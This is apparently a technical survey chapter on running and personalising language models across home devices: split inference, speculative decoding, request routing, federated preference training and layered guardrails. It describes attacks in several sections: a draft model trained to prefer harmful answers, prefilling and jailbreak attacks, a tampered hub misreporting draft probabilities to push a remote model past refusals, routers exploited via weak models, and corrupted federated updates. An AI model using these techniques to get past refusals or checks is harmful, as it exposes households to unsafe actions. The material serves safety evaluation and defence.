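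This rule protects the text better than the model's behavior, because trusted layers on the hub still process whatever activations the untrusted machines send back. A developer could also reserve trusted machines for the layers that matter most for refusals, but this would help only if refusals depend mostly on a few layers, which was not true of every model in the cache experiments.

The controller chooses a layout by minimising a weighted sum of delay, uneven workload and privacy violations. The sum doesn't measure whether the model still gives the same answers. A 32-layer model can be cut into three consecutive parts in 465 ways, before counting which machine gets which part. If all the machines have the same chips, software and precision, the developer has little reason to test every cut. In a mixed network, it would be safer to let the controller choose only from a few layouts that the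 developer has tested.

Djuhera and colleagues also suggest undoing damage from fine-tuning by replacing individual layers with safer ones or merging the two. They cite an existing method for this, SafeMERGE, but did not test it in a split model. Their performance figures, such as a delay of 200 milliseconds instead of 500, are expectations based on other studies.

Such a repair would be convenient in a split model, since only one machine would need new weights. But the replacement layer has to work with activations from neighbouring layers, and it is meant to change what the model computes, so the developer would have to test the whole repaired model again.

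The same mechanism could install a less safe layer. *Intelligent Orchestration of Distributed Large Foundation Model Inference at the Edge* (Koch, Djuhera and Binotto, 2025), a longer version of the proposal, suggests that machines accept only commands with a valid cryptographic signature from the controller. That would stop a stranger on the home network from rearranging the model, but not someone who had taken over the controller.

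## Sharing work between a small local model and a large remote one

A model split across several machines needs all of them to generate each token. The hub could instead run a small model and send requests to a much larger one in a data centre. How much the small model's behaviour matters then depends on which model determines the assistant's final response.

### Writing ahead and checking

In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens ahead, say five. The large target model then checks all five in one pass through its weights by calculating its own probabilities at each position. It would need five passes to generate them itself. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, made a 70-billion-parameter model 2 to 2.5 times faster this way.

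Let *p*(*v*) be the target's probability for a token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the draft's, after the same preceding text. The software goes through the drafted tokens in order:

1. It accepts a drafted token *v* with probability min(1, *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)).
2. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, giving each token a probability proportional to max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)).
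3. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities.

Suppose a stranger asks the assistant to open the door. The target model would refuse with probability 0.9 and the draft model with probability 0.2. When the draft proposes refusing, the software always accepts, because 0.9 / 0.2 is more than 1. When the draft proposes complying, which happens 80% of the time, the software accepts with probability 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5%, so the assistant complies in 10% of all cases. In the remaining 70%, the software rejects the proposal and chooses refusal instead, because refusal is the only token to which the target gives more probability than the draft does. Refusals therefore total 20% + 70% = 90%, exactly the target's rate.

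The general proof adds up the two ways in which a token *v* can appear. The draft proposes it and the software accepts it with probability

*q*(*v*) × min(1, *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)) = min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)).

The chance of a rejection is what these accepted shares leave over, *R* = 1 − Σ min(*p*(*u*), *q*(*u*)), summed over every token *u* in the vocabulary. This equals Σ max(0, *p*(*u*) − *q*(*u*)), so after a rejection the software draws *v* with probability max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)) / *R*. Multiplying by *R*, the chance of getting that far, cancels the denominator. The total is

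min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) + max(0, *p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)) = *p*(*v*).

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives a proof for single tokens, and *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the result to whole sequences. The proof holds whatever the draft's quality. A bad draft only slows the system, by raising *R*, the total variation between the two models. The rule is simpler under greedy decoding, where the software accepts a drafted token only if it is the target's first choice. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues add that the guarantee holds "within hardware numerics", since checking several tokens together can change how a processor rounds.

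### A draft trained to prefer harmful answers

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar tested whether the guarantee holds in real software. The core experiment used 16,783 samples and three pairs of Llama and Qwen models, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Under the strict acceptance rule, 90.66% of 2,859 answers were identical to those the target wrote alone. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 to rounding. Only 10 of those changed the label on a safety question, and the study detected no overall change in safety.

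Kadadekar then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft on human preference data with the labels reversed, so that it favoured harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests, down from 93% before the training. When it was paired with an unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, the output was identical to that produced with the ordinary draft in all 4,006 samples, which came from running 953 prompts under several settings. This result follows from the mathematics, but the experiment shows that the software also kept the draft's preferences from affecting the text users receive.

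Kadadekar tested only at temperature zero, with one version of the serving program vLLM, two model families and single-turn prompts. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter target with an 8-billion-parameter draft. Together they refused 83.9% of harmful requests, but the target was not run alone, so we can't tell whether the draft changed the refusal rate.

Some of the study's equivalence tests, which check whether a difference stays within a set margin, are doubtful. Switching the number format from FP16 to BF16 left only 36% to 53% of answers identical and moved one Qwen pair's jailbreak score by 2.7 points, which Kadadekar counts as equivalent within a 3-point margin. Passing with a difference that large would take nearly 8,000 samples even in the most favourable case, but the pair had about 4,000 across all its tests. The near-identical text in the core experiment is better evidence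 than the passed equivalence tests.

### Accepting more of the draft

Developers can gain speed by loosening the acceptance rule. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* describes a setting that allows a token up to twice the probability the target model gives it. In the door example, this setting doubles the chance of accepting a proposal to comply, from 12.5% to 25%. The draft model proposes complying 80% of the time, so the assistant opens the door in 20% of cases instead of 10%.

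*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six relaxed methods at temperature zero. The draft models had 0.6 or 1 billion parameters, and the main target models had 8 billion. The paper reports how much of the gap between draft and target each method preserved. The table converts these averages back into percentages for 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 school mathematics problems.

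| Set-up | Llama: successful attacks | Llama: correct mathematics | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: correct mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft alone | 89.5% | 41% | 80.5% | 50% |
| Target alone | 8.5% | 82% | 10.5% | 93% |
| Exact acceptance | about 16% | about 81% | about 9% | 93% |
| Relaxed acceptance, average | about 34% | about 79% | about 26% | about 90% |

Accepting drafted tokens less strictly lowered mathematics scores by about 3 points on average but let through far more attacks. These averages include aggressive settings that a careful developer might avoid. However, resistance to attacks often began to fall when the software accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while mathematics and programming scores sometimes didn't fall until about 70%.

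In the third row, exact acceptance should have left Llama's 8.5% unchanged apart from rounding, but the rate nearly doubled, a difference of about 15 answers. Rounding, errors by the judge model or a software fault could each explain it. A developer should not assume that Kadadekar's result holds on another system without repeating the test there.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the damage mainly to the first few tokens of an answer. Output under the relaxed rule differed most from the target model's there, and those tokens largely determined whether an attack succeeded. Errors in mathematics, by contrast, can occur anywhere in a solution. Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first tokens and the relaxed rule afterwards. Protecting one token cut the attack success rate on the Qwen pair from about 26% to 7%. The Llama pair needed four protected tokens to fall from about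 34% to 8%, with almost no loss of speed.

A home assistant's commands may not fit this pattern. If every command starts with a fixed preamble and the name of a device, the choice between "lock" and "unlock" comes later, possibly after the protected tokens. MARS, one of the relaxed methods, accepts the target's second choice when its score is close to the first. If the target scores "ask" slightly above "unlock", MARS can accept whichever of the two the draft proposes. Because commands are short, a developer could apply the exact rule to every token and lose little time.

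### A local draft and a changing remote model

*SPADE* (Bajpai, Upadhyay and Hanawal, 2026) put a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft model on a local graphics card and its 8-billion-parameter target model on a server. The server's model ran about 30 times per answer instead of 133. A judge model gave the target's answers 4.45 out of five, the draft's 3.39 and the pair's 4.38. The paper describes this as no loss of accuracy. The small gap between the pair and the target may be chance, since exact acceptance should produce no difference on average. The evaluation covered quality and speed but not refusals.

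Speculative decoding gives the household no extra privacy, because the remote model needs the whole conversation to check the local model's draft. It also needs the probabilities the local model assigned. *AsymSpec* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the probabilities of every token in Qwen3's vocabulary for four drafted positions take up 1.16 mebibytes, which would take about a second to send at 10 megabits per second. To decide whether to accept a drafted token, the remote model needs only that token and its probability from the local model. The full list is needed to draw a replacement when a token is rejected.

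AsymSpec therefore uploads only the short form. After a rejection, the server sends its most probable tokens, and the device calculates how far a replacement drawn from this shortened list could depart from the exact rule. If the possible error exceeds a set budget, the server sends more. Yang and colleagues warn that without this check, a shortened correction can change the target's distribution. A nonzero budget also permits small departures, so a developer who wants exact behaviour has to set it to zero.

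The proof also assumes that the device reports its true probabilities. Suppose someone tampers with the hub so that it always proposes complying but reports a draft probability of 0.1. If the remote model also gives complying a probability of 0.1, the server calculates 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 and always accepts. The person already controls the hub, so they don't need this trick to open the front door, but they could use it to make the remote model continue a dangerous answer that it would have refused to begin. Greedy decoding prevents this because the server then compares tokens without using the draft's probabilities.

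Remote models also change more often than local ones. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *FlexSpec*, paired a fixed Llama 2 7B draft with three versions of a 70-billion-parameter target. The target accepted 72% of drafted tokens in its general version, 45% after training on mathematics and 18% after training on code. If each token in a five-token draft has the same independent chance α of acceptance, a round yields on average

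1 + α + α² + α³ + α⁴ + α⁵

tokens. That is about 3.1 at 72% and 1.2 at 18%, where drafting hardly helps. Sending every device a new 3.2 GB draft after each update would take about 48 minutes per device on a 10-megabit connection.

FlexSpec keeps the local draft model fixed and builds it around a frozen component shared with every version of the target model. It also varies the number of tokens drafted at a time with the quality of the wireless signal. With exact acceptance, an old draft model cannot make the assistant less safe while the assistant is online. But an update to the remote model can change how the assistant treats a stranger even though nothing on the hub has changed, so a developer has to test each new target before the hubs start using it.

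### Changing the probabilities on purpose

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses the small model to make the large one more cautious. It addresses prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Many models refuse mainly through their first few words, so a compliant opening can lead them to complete an answer they would otherwise have refused to give.

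The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to stop even after such an opening. They then combined its probabilities with those of a larger model:

*P*_combined = *P*_large + α (*P*_small − *P*_large).

For Llama 2, the method starts with α, the small model's weight, at 0.3 and considers mostly tokens that both models rank highly. It counts how often the combined model accepts the small model's proposals. If agreement is low, which suggests a harmful request, the method raises α to 0.8 and also considers tokens that only one model ranks highly. For example, if the large model would refuse with probability 0.2 and the small one with probability 0.9, the combined model refuses with probability 0.41 when α is 0.3 and 0.76 when α is 0.8.

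With ten harmful tokens already written, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B fell from 33.0% to 3.6%. With 40, it fell from 34.6% to 9.7%. Needless refusals rose from 20.0% to 20.8% when labelled by a judge model, or from 26.8% to 30.4% when counted by searching for refusal phrases. Llama 2 13B took 29% less time per token, but its score on school mathematics dropped from 32.3% to 26.5%.

Here the small model's faults do reach the user, because the system no longer reproduces the large model's probabilities. Wang and colleagues accept this in exchange for better resistance to attacks. The developer has to test the combination as a new variant, including on harmless requests. The results depend heavily on how the system responds when it detects danger. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen target, *SafeSpec* (2026), a newer method, held successful attacks to 5% and needless refusals to 11%. A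 version that refused whenever it detected danger cut successful attacks to 1% but refused 67% of the harmless test requests.

### Routing whole requests

A router sends each request to one model, which writes the whole answer. The large model doesn't check the small model's answers, so the small model's refusal rate applies to every request it receives. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 8.5% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter one. If a router sent half of those attacks to each model, 49% would succeed.

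Real routers may send harmful requests to the weaker model more often than an even split would. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral 7B. The routers sent most prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to Mistral, which is easy to jailbreak. Routers that estimate difficulty may rate a short, dangerous request as easy.

A small model can be more cautious than the larger one when requests are direct. In Kadadekar's study, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama refused 93% of direct harmful requests, while the 3-billion-parameter target refused 79%, though the two may have been tested on different prompts. The same small model did very badly against the jailbreaks in the other study, so a developer who tests a local model only with direct requests could wrongly conclude that routing to it is safe.

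*Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) observes that earlier routers use a single measure of quality and do not account for security. Its router predicts usefulness and security separately for each combination of model and answer-length limit. It can then send an ordinary question to the most useful combination and a suspicious one to the safest. This protection depends on how well the router recognises suspicious requests.

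Routing is harder in conversations. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) reports that existing routers treat each query in isolation. Someone might tell the assistant that a neighbour is away and that they want to look around her flat, then say "unlock the side door". On its own, the last message looks like a simple command for the local model. A home assistant would be safer if it routed requests by their possible consequences as well as their difficulty, sending every unlock request to the stronger model along with the preceding conversation.

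### When the connection fails

If the hub drafts commands for a remote model to check and the internet connection drops partway through one, the hub should discard the unfinished command and start again in a separate offline mode. Suppose the remote model has approved "set the heating to 2" when the connection drops. The hub's draft continues with "7", but the remote model would have chosen "0". If the hub treats the unchecked token as final, it heats the bedroom to 27 degrees instead of 20.

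In that mode the small model answers alone, and the proof no longer applies. In the door example, the chance of complying with the stranger rises from 10% to 80%. If the connection is down 1% of the time, the average rate over the year is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80%, or 10.7%, which hides the increase. But a burglar can get the 80% rate at any time by cutting the cable.

The loss of ability varies by task. In the SPADE experiment, Bajpai and colleagues found that the small model scored 4.41 on summaries, close to the target's 4.61, but 3.19 on mathematics, against the target's 4.88. The car test by Afroze and colleagues is a closer guide to judgements about people, and in that test the smaller local model never recognised when to ask for confirmation. Some draft models may be unable to answer alone. FlexSpec's system model allows for a draft model about the size of a single layer of the target,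 which is enough to guess the next few words but probably too small to manage a home.

The developer therefore has to choose what the assistant may do offline and test the local model by itself on those tasks. The hub could still operate lights, lock doors and adjust the heating within fixed limits. It could decline to unlock anything by voice and tell the owner to use a key or a code. It should also say it is offline, so a refusal does not look like a fault.

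Slow connections need the same care as broken ones. If the hub switches to the small model after two seconds without a reply, the assistant can switch back and forth between two standards of conduct in one conversation when the network is congested. The hub would prevent this by keeping the stricter offline limits until the connection has been stable for a few minutes. When the connection to the remote model returns, that model needs a record of what the hub did in the meantime. The hub should drop outdated requests, such as one from an hour ago to open the garage.

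### Several models answering together

A household could rely less on the remote model by letting the hub, a laptop and a phone each propose an action. Suppose each device wrongly proposes unlocking the door 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance of wrongly unlocking the door then depends on the rule for combining their proposals.

| Rule for unlocking | Chance of wrongly unlocking |
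|---|---|
| Any one model is enough | 27.1% |
| At least two must agree | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% |

The three devices' errors may not be independent. If the devices run compressed copies of the same model, they may all make the same mistake, and then every rule gives a 10% error rate. Using different model families would probably help, although models trained on similar data can share weaknesses. Requiring agreement also makes the assistant more likely to refuse to unlock for its owner. If each model independently unlocks for the owner 90% of the time, all three unlock only 73% of the time.

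In other designs, one model reads the drafts and writes the final answer. That model's behavior matters most, since it can follow a bad draft or ignore two good ones. The drafts are also part of its input, so someone who controls the phone could plant instructions in a draft for the hub to follow. Molinari and Ciravegna describe PlanGEN, in which separate agents check constraints, verify plans and select one. In a home, the checking agent would need the speaker's identity as well as the other models' drafts.

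## Learning from users on their own devices

In the designs so far, the home assistant's model changes only when the developer releases a new one. The model could also learn from the household. If the owner keeps changing the assistant's temperature setting from 20 degrees to 18, training on the device could teach the model to choose 18.

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines personalised preference alignment as tailoring a model to individual users' preferences. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without handing over their raw data. A system can combine the two by sharing some weights and keeping others private. Personalising a shared model in 10,000 homes creates 10,000 variants, so the developer can no longer test just one model.

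### The size of an adapter

Devices usually train an adapter because it is much smaller than the model. For each weight matrix *W*, LoRA trains two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then uses *W* + *BA*. The width of the narrow matrices, called the rank, sets the adapter's size. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, which holds 589,824 numbers, while its rank-8 adapter holds 12,288.

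A rank-16 adapter for the four attention matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B has 16.8 million parameters. At 32 bits each, that is 67 MB, which takes about a minute to upload at 10 megabits per second. In *Vision Paper*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) give a figure of 168 million for a model of this size, but they also say a rank-16 adapter cuts communication about 2,000-fold, which would mean only 3.5 million.

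### Federated averaging on phones

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FedMobileAgent*, used federated learning to train an agent that operates phone apps. The training data are screenshots and actions from ordinary phone use. Users don't write down what they are trying to do, so a model on the phone describes each step and then summarises the whole sequence, called an episode, as an instruction. Training then repeats four steps:

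1. The server sends the current shared model to a random selection of phones. With LoRA, only the adapter has to travel once a phone has the base model.
2. Each phone trains the adapter on its own episodes.
3. The phones upload their adapters and keep the screenshots.
4. The server averages the adapters, giving more weight to phones with more data.

Standard federated averaging weights each phone by its number of steps. Wang and colleagues add the phone's number of episodes, multiplied by roughly the average episode length. Suppose two phones each have 100 steps, one from 25 short episodes and the other from 5 long ones. The average length across both phones is about 6.7 steps, so the phone with short episodes gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

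The experiments used phones simulated from public data. Given only the overall instruction, the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B chose the correct next action 27.7% of the time. Training on 1,000 human-labelled episodes in one place raised this to 54.3%, but spreading the same episodes over ten phones gave only 39.2%. With 7,000 automatically labelled episodes split evenly across 140 phones, accuracy reached 52.3%. The federated models had fewer training steps, which may explain part of the gap. When phones had uneven amounts of data, the new weighting improved accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

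The study scores an action as correct if it matches what the user did, so it measures task alignment. Its training data consist of completed actions, with no examples of when to refuse. A month later, *FedMABench* (2025) still described a lack of public data for training such agents across users.

### Why averaging the factors gives the wrong average

Suppose each adapter has only one number in *B* and one in *A*. One home learns 1 and 1, with an effect of 1 × 1 = 1. Another learns 3 and 3, with an effect of 9. The average effect is 5, but a server that averages the factors separately gets 2 and 2, with an effect of 4. In general,

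mean of *ba* = (mean of *b*) × (mean of *a*) + covariance of *b* and *a*,

and separate averaging drops the covariance, which is 1 here. Sometimes nothing is left. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have an effect of 1, but their factors average to zero.

*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) averages the two factors separately. The resulting error is probably modest when devices start each round from the same adapter and train only briefly, because their factors then stay close.

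A server can avoid the error by multiplying each device's matrices first and then averaging the products. However, the average of ten rank-8 products can have rank 80, so the server may have to send back an adapter ten times as large. Another option is to give every device the same fixed *A* and train only *B*, which makes the average exact but the adapter less flexible.

Jiang and Sarkar's method, pFedDPO, keeps the adapters on users' devices and averages the base model's weights instead. This was practical for their 82-million-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would require uploading 14 GB per round, which takes about three hours at 10 megabits per second, and their experiment ran for 80 rounds.

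### Learning from comparisons

Home devices can also train models on users' preferences. In the simplest method, FedDPO, each device runs direct preference optimization on its own pairs of answers, and the server averages the results. Households rarely produce such pairs, because the assistant normally gives one answer at a time. In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) tested KTO, which learns from ratings of single answers instead. With Alpaca-7B, KTO did better than direct preference optimization on all three benchmarks, including AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

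Disagreement between users is a harder problem. *FedPDPO* reports that preference training ranked the better answer higher 87.2% of the time when clients (the participating devices) had similar data, but only 80.3% when their data differed. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on the error that remains in this kind of training. The bound includes a term for how much the clients' updates differ, and Jiang and Sarkar note that more rounds cannot remove this term if the step size stays fixed.

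FedBiscuit, from *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), is a common baseline for newer methods. Each device trains a small preference model to predict which of two answers its user would prefer. The server averages these preference models within groups of similar devices. The averaged models then vote on the main language model's answers, and the server trains the language model on the winners.

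Four methods from 2026 tailor models more closely to individual users. FedPDPO shares an adapter but keeps each client's output layer private, and pFedDPO keeps a private adapter for each client. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FedVPA-GP, which summarises each client's preferences as a short list of numbers that a shared judge uses to favour different answers for different clients. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) presents APO, which groups users whose updates are compatible, learns a starting point for each group and adapts it to each user with 20 of that user's examples.

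| Method | Models | Clients | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B | 53 or 200 | Gemma's summaries beat human ones 83.8% of the time; FedDPO 49.0%, untrained model 67.3% |
| FedPDPO | DistilGPT2 (82 million parameters), TinyLlama 1.1B | 3 to 11 | DistilGPT2 ranked 85.2% of test pairs correctly with 10 clients; best rival 80.4% |
| FedVPA-GP | Qwen2 0.5B, Gemma 2B | 10, 50 or 100 | With 100 clients, Gemma beat a frozen baseline on helpfulness 60.2% of the time; FedDPO 41.2% |
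| APO | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B | 15 in a preliminary test | Llama scored 0.79 on users' weighted preferences; federated averaging 0.74 |
| pFedDPO | DistilGPT2 | 5 | About 80% of pairs ranked correctly, similar to FedDPO |

These clients are slices of public data sets, not people using an assistant at home. The pFedDPO figure was also measured on pairs the model had trained on, so it doesn't show that the model learned preferences that carry over to new answers.

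Grouping users may help less than expected, even with the more elaborate methods. On the summary test, a simpler version of FedBiscuit with one shared judge scored 86.7%, higher than any version with several judges. In APO, replacing a simpler grouping method with the new one raised the average score only from 0.70 to 0.72.

### When homes disagree

Suppose 60% of homes want the assistant to act unasked and 40% want it to consult them first. Training one model on their pooled preferences can favor the majority by far more than 60 to 40. Under the preference formula, the ideal trained model's odds of acting unasked are its starting odds multiplied by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With even starting odds and β at 0.1, that gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant would act unasked 98% of the time in every home.

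The table compares four policies. It counts an unwanted question as a cost of 1 and an unwanted action as 10.

| Policy | Decisions that match the home's wish | Cost per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always act, as the majority wants | 60% | 400 |
| Always ask | 40% | 60 |
| Act at random 60% of the time | 52% | 264 |
| Separate adapters that identify the home's wish 90% of the time | 90% | 46 |

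The random mixture matches fewer preferences than majority rule and makes the assistant unpredictable for everyone. Asking does less harm than majority rule whenever an unwanted action is more than 1.5 times as bad as an unwanted question. This is surely the case for a front door but may not be for a reading lamp. Separate adapters do best here, although a settings switch would let each home state its preference without any training.

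Experiments with uneven groups show a similar pattern. Koo and colleagues split ten clients into two groups, giving one only comparisons about helpfulness and the other only comparisons about harmlessness. When the harmlessness group shrank from 80% to 20% of clients, FedBiscuit's win rate on harmlessness fell from 78.2% to 70.2%, while FedVPA-GP's fell only from 90.3% to 87.2%.

Majority labels can also match some individuals' preferences less often than chance. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a data set with eight simulated users. The majority's choices matched one user's preferences only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

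*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) connects such problems to social choice theory, which studies rules for combining people's preferences. Federated averaging already contains such a rule, because it usually weights clients by how much data they have. If the homes that want to be consulted give three times as much feedback as the others, they supply two-thirds of the data and become the majority. Giving every home equal weight prevents this, but then a family of five counts the same as someone who lives alone.

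The adapter learns mainly from whoever gives feedback, probably the person who installed the assistant. Guests and children may have no influence on it, because guests are unlikely to rate the assistant and toddlers can't. A separate adapter for each resident would help only if the assistant reliably recognised who was speaking.

Counting everyone's preferences would still not protect everyone's interests. For example, a child may want the assistant to open the gate to the swimming pool. Rules about such actions should stay outside the adapter, so that feedback cannot change them. So should rules that protect a guest's ability to leave the house or learn that a microphone is on.

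### Losing refusals to harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when all the examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues pointed this out in 2023. Wei and colleagues later saw the same effect in Llama 2, and Budathoki and colleagues saw it in Gemma 2 in September 2026.

One likely reason is that harmless examples nearly always show the model doing what someone asked. A household's records might contain hundreds of unlock commands that the assistant rightly carried out and none that it refused. Suppose training on them adds 3 to the log-odds of complying with any request. If the model used to refuse a request 95% of the time, it would now refuse it only 49% of the time. If it used to refuse 99.9% of the time, it would still refuse 98% of the time.

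Learning individual preferences may add to the problem. Dong and colleagues found that personalisation lowered results on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They tested reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, so this is evidence that the scoring became less cautious, but it doesn't show that assistants would refuse fewer harmful requests. FedVPA-GP raises a different concern because it treats harmlessness as a preference that can differ between homes. That may suit the tone of an answer, but a household's preferences should not affect whether the assistant helps a burglar. Koo and colleagues themselves call for safety guardrails alongside personalisation.

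The developer can mix examples of proper refusal into the local training data. In the distillation study, training on plain text preserved more refusals, and Q-realign restored many during quantization. For federated systems, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar suggest requiring training on safety data and checking each uploaded model.

A server cannot check an adapter that never leaves the home, so the device would have to test it. Generating 20-token answers to 300 test requests would take ten minutes at ten tokens per second. At 0.7 joules per token, the answers would use 4,200 joules, about 8% of the phone battery in the earlier example, plus the energy for processing the prompts.

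In direct preference optimization, β keeps the trained model close to its starting point, P₀. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar also propose regularly replacing P₀ with the current shared model, so that all clients train against the same one. This could weaken β as a safeguard, because P₀ changes with each replacement, and over many rounds the model could drift far from the version the developer tested.

### Corrupted updates

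Some devices may send faulty or deliberately altered updates. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue that distributed training limits the damage because each client influences only its own contribution. But plain averaging does not limit how far one client can shift the result. If nine devices send an update of 1 and the tenth sends −91, the average is −8.2.

The server can cap the size of each update. With a cap of 1, the tenth home could lower the average only from 1 to 0.8. The server could also use the median instead of the average, since the median stays at 1 whatever that home sends, or discard updates that differ greatly from the others.

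These defences can discard the sincere preferences of a minority. If six homes send 1 because they want the assistant to act and four send −1 because they want it to ask, the average is 0.2 but the median is 1, the same as if all ten had sent 1. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar acknowledge that an attacker's update can look just like one from people with unusual but sincere preferences. They propose comparing updates with those of a few trusted clients, or testing whether an update changes the model's choices on prompts with known safe answers. Neither fully solves the problem, and someone has to decide which clients to trust.

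Robust methods also require more computation. Comparing every pair of updates from 200 clients takes 19,900 comparisons per round. Encryption that lets the server see only the combined update protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting individual updates for signs of tampering.

### Does keeping data local make alignment more faithful?

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue that hospitals, legal clinics and communities often cannot or will not send sensitive preferences to a central server. They think training locally would let these groups take part, so the shared model would reflect a wider range of people.

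Where the data is stored makes no difference by itself. If every device takes one training step from the same weights and the server averages the steps, weighted by data size, the result is exactly the step the server would have taken on the pooled data. When devices take several steps between averages, their weights diverge and the result no longer matches training on pooled data. Any gain in faithfulness therefore has to come from data that people would otherwise withhold, or from the parts of the model that stay personal. The experiments described here did not test whether people share more feedback, or more honest feedback, when it stays on their devices.

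Direct comparisons mostly favour central training. In the phone experiment, it was 15 points more accurate on the same human-labelled data. In a very small test by Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, with five clients and a 16-million-parameter model, central training reduced the preference loss to about 0.42. The best federated version reached 0.62, and another stayed near 0.69, the loss before any training. In Jiang and Sarkar's other experiment, central training was about 5 points less accurate, but the central model learned from 4 pairs per step, while the federated one learned from 20 across its five clients. Jiang and Sarkar do not treat this result as a failure of central training in principle.

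Local data can also mislead, because feedback on actions records what people did or tolerated, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. For example, someone who taps "yes" on every confirmation out of habit may teach the assistant to stop asking, even though they would be alarmed if it unlocked the door without checking.

Keeping raw data on the device does not guarantee privacy either. FedVPA-GP's server receives each participating client's preference summary and sends it to other clients in the next round. When a device is too small to train the model alone, it can run a few layers and leave the rest to a server, an approach called split learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, warn that the activations and gradients passed between the device and the server can reveal private text. The training labels are the correct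 next tokens in the user's text, so sending them to the server reveals that text. Keeping the last layers on the device as well avoids sending the labels, but doubles the communication.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result, usually by capping the size of each update and adding random noise. The noise can be much larger than the update. In one setting that Jiang, Liu and Sarkar used, each update had 4,096 numbers and a maximum length of 1, while the noise had a typical length of about 310. Averaging would need about 96,000 devices to bring the noise down to the size of the update.

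*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that training with a different way of adding randomness performs comparably to ordinary preference training. However, the method protects individual comparisons, not everything a user contributes. It might hide whether the owner rejected one heating suggestion, but hundreds of such choices together could still reveal when the house is usually empty.

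## Safeguards and updates on devices the developer does not control

Once the home assistant is running in someone's hallway, the developer can't see what people ask it or be sure which version is running. Some of its good conduct, such as refusing to unlock the door for a stranger, comes from training. This conduct is part of the weights and goes wherever the model goes, but compression and fine-tuning can weaken it. Other protection comes from checks around the model, such as a guard model or a rule in the lock's software. Rounding the model's weights does not affect these separate programs, but whoever builds the app can leave them out, and an owner can switch them off.

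### Four decisions about one request

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) organises existing checks around a small model as four decisions: admission, routing, evidence and release. These decisions would apply, for example, when someone asks the home assistant how to silence the smoke alarm.

1. At admission, software compares the request with lists of harmless and harmful patterns and runs a classifier that looks for jailbreaks. A harmless match admits the request at once. Otherwise, a harmful match or an alarm from the classifier rejects it.
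2. For routing, a language model labels the request's purpose with the help of similar examples. The label selects handling instructions, for instance for someone who may be at risk of self-harm.
3. For evidence, the system searches a document collection, here perhaps the alarm's manual. If a passage matches well enough, it goes into the model's prompt.
4. Before release, software screens the answer for harmful content and compares it with several alternative answers. The model also checks it against the manual. The system then delivers the answer or replaces it with a safe one.

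Because a harmless match overrides the other admission checks, an overly broad pattern would give attackers an easy way in.

Later decisions use the results of earlier ones. To measure how much this matters, Zhou and colleagues hid the retrieved passages from the release check on 200 questions and left every component in place. Correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, as the system blocked 34.0% of answers, up from 5.5%. The answers it released were no less faithful, since about 96% of those it could check agreed with the passages in both cases. In the smoke alarm example, this kind of failure would mean withholding correct instructions from someone whose alarm is sounding.

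On 400 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 15.75% of the time against Qwen3-4B alone and 0.25% with the full system. Removing the admission checks raised the rate to 6.75%. Removing only the release checks left it at 0.25%, so on this test the release checks helped only when the admission checks were missing.

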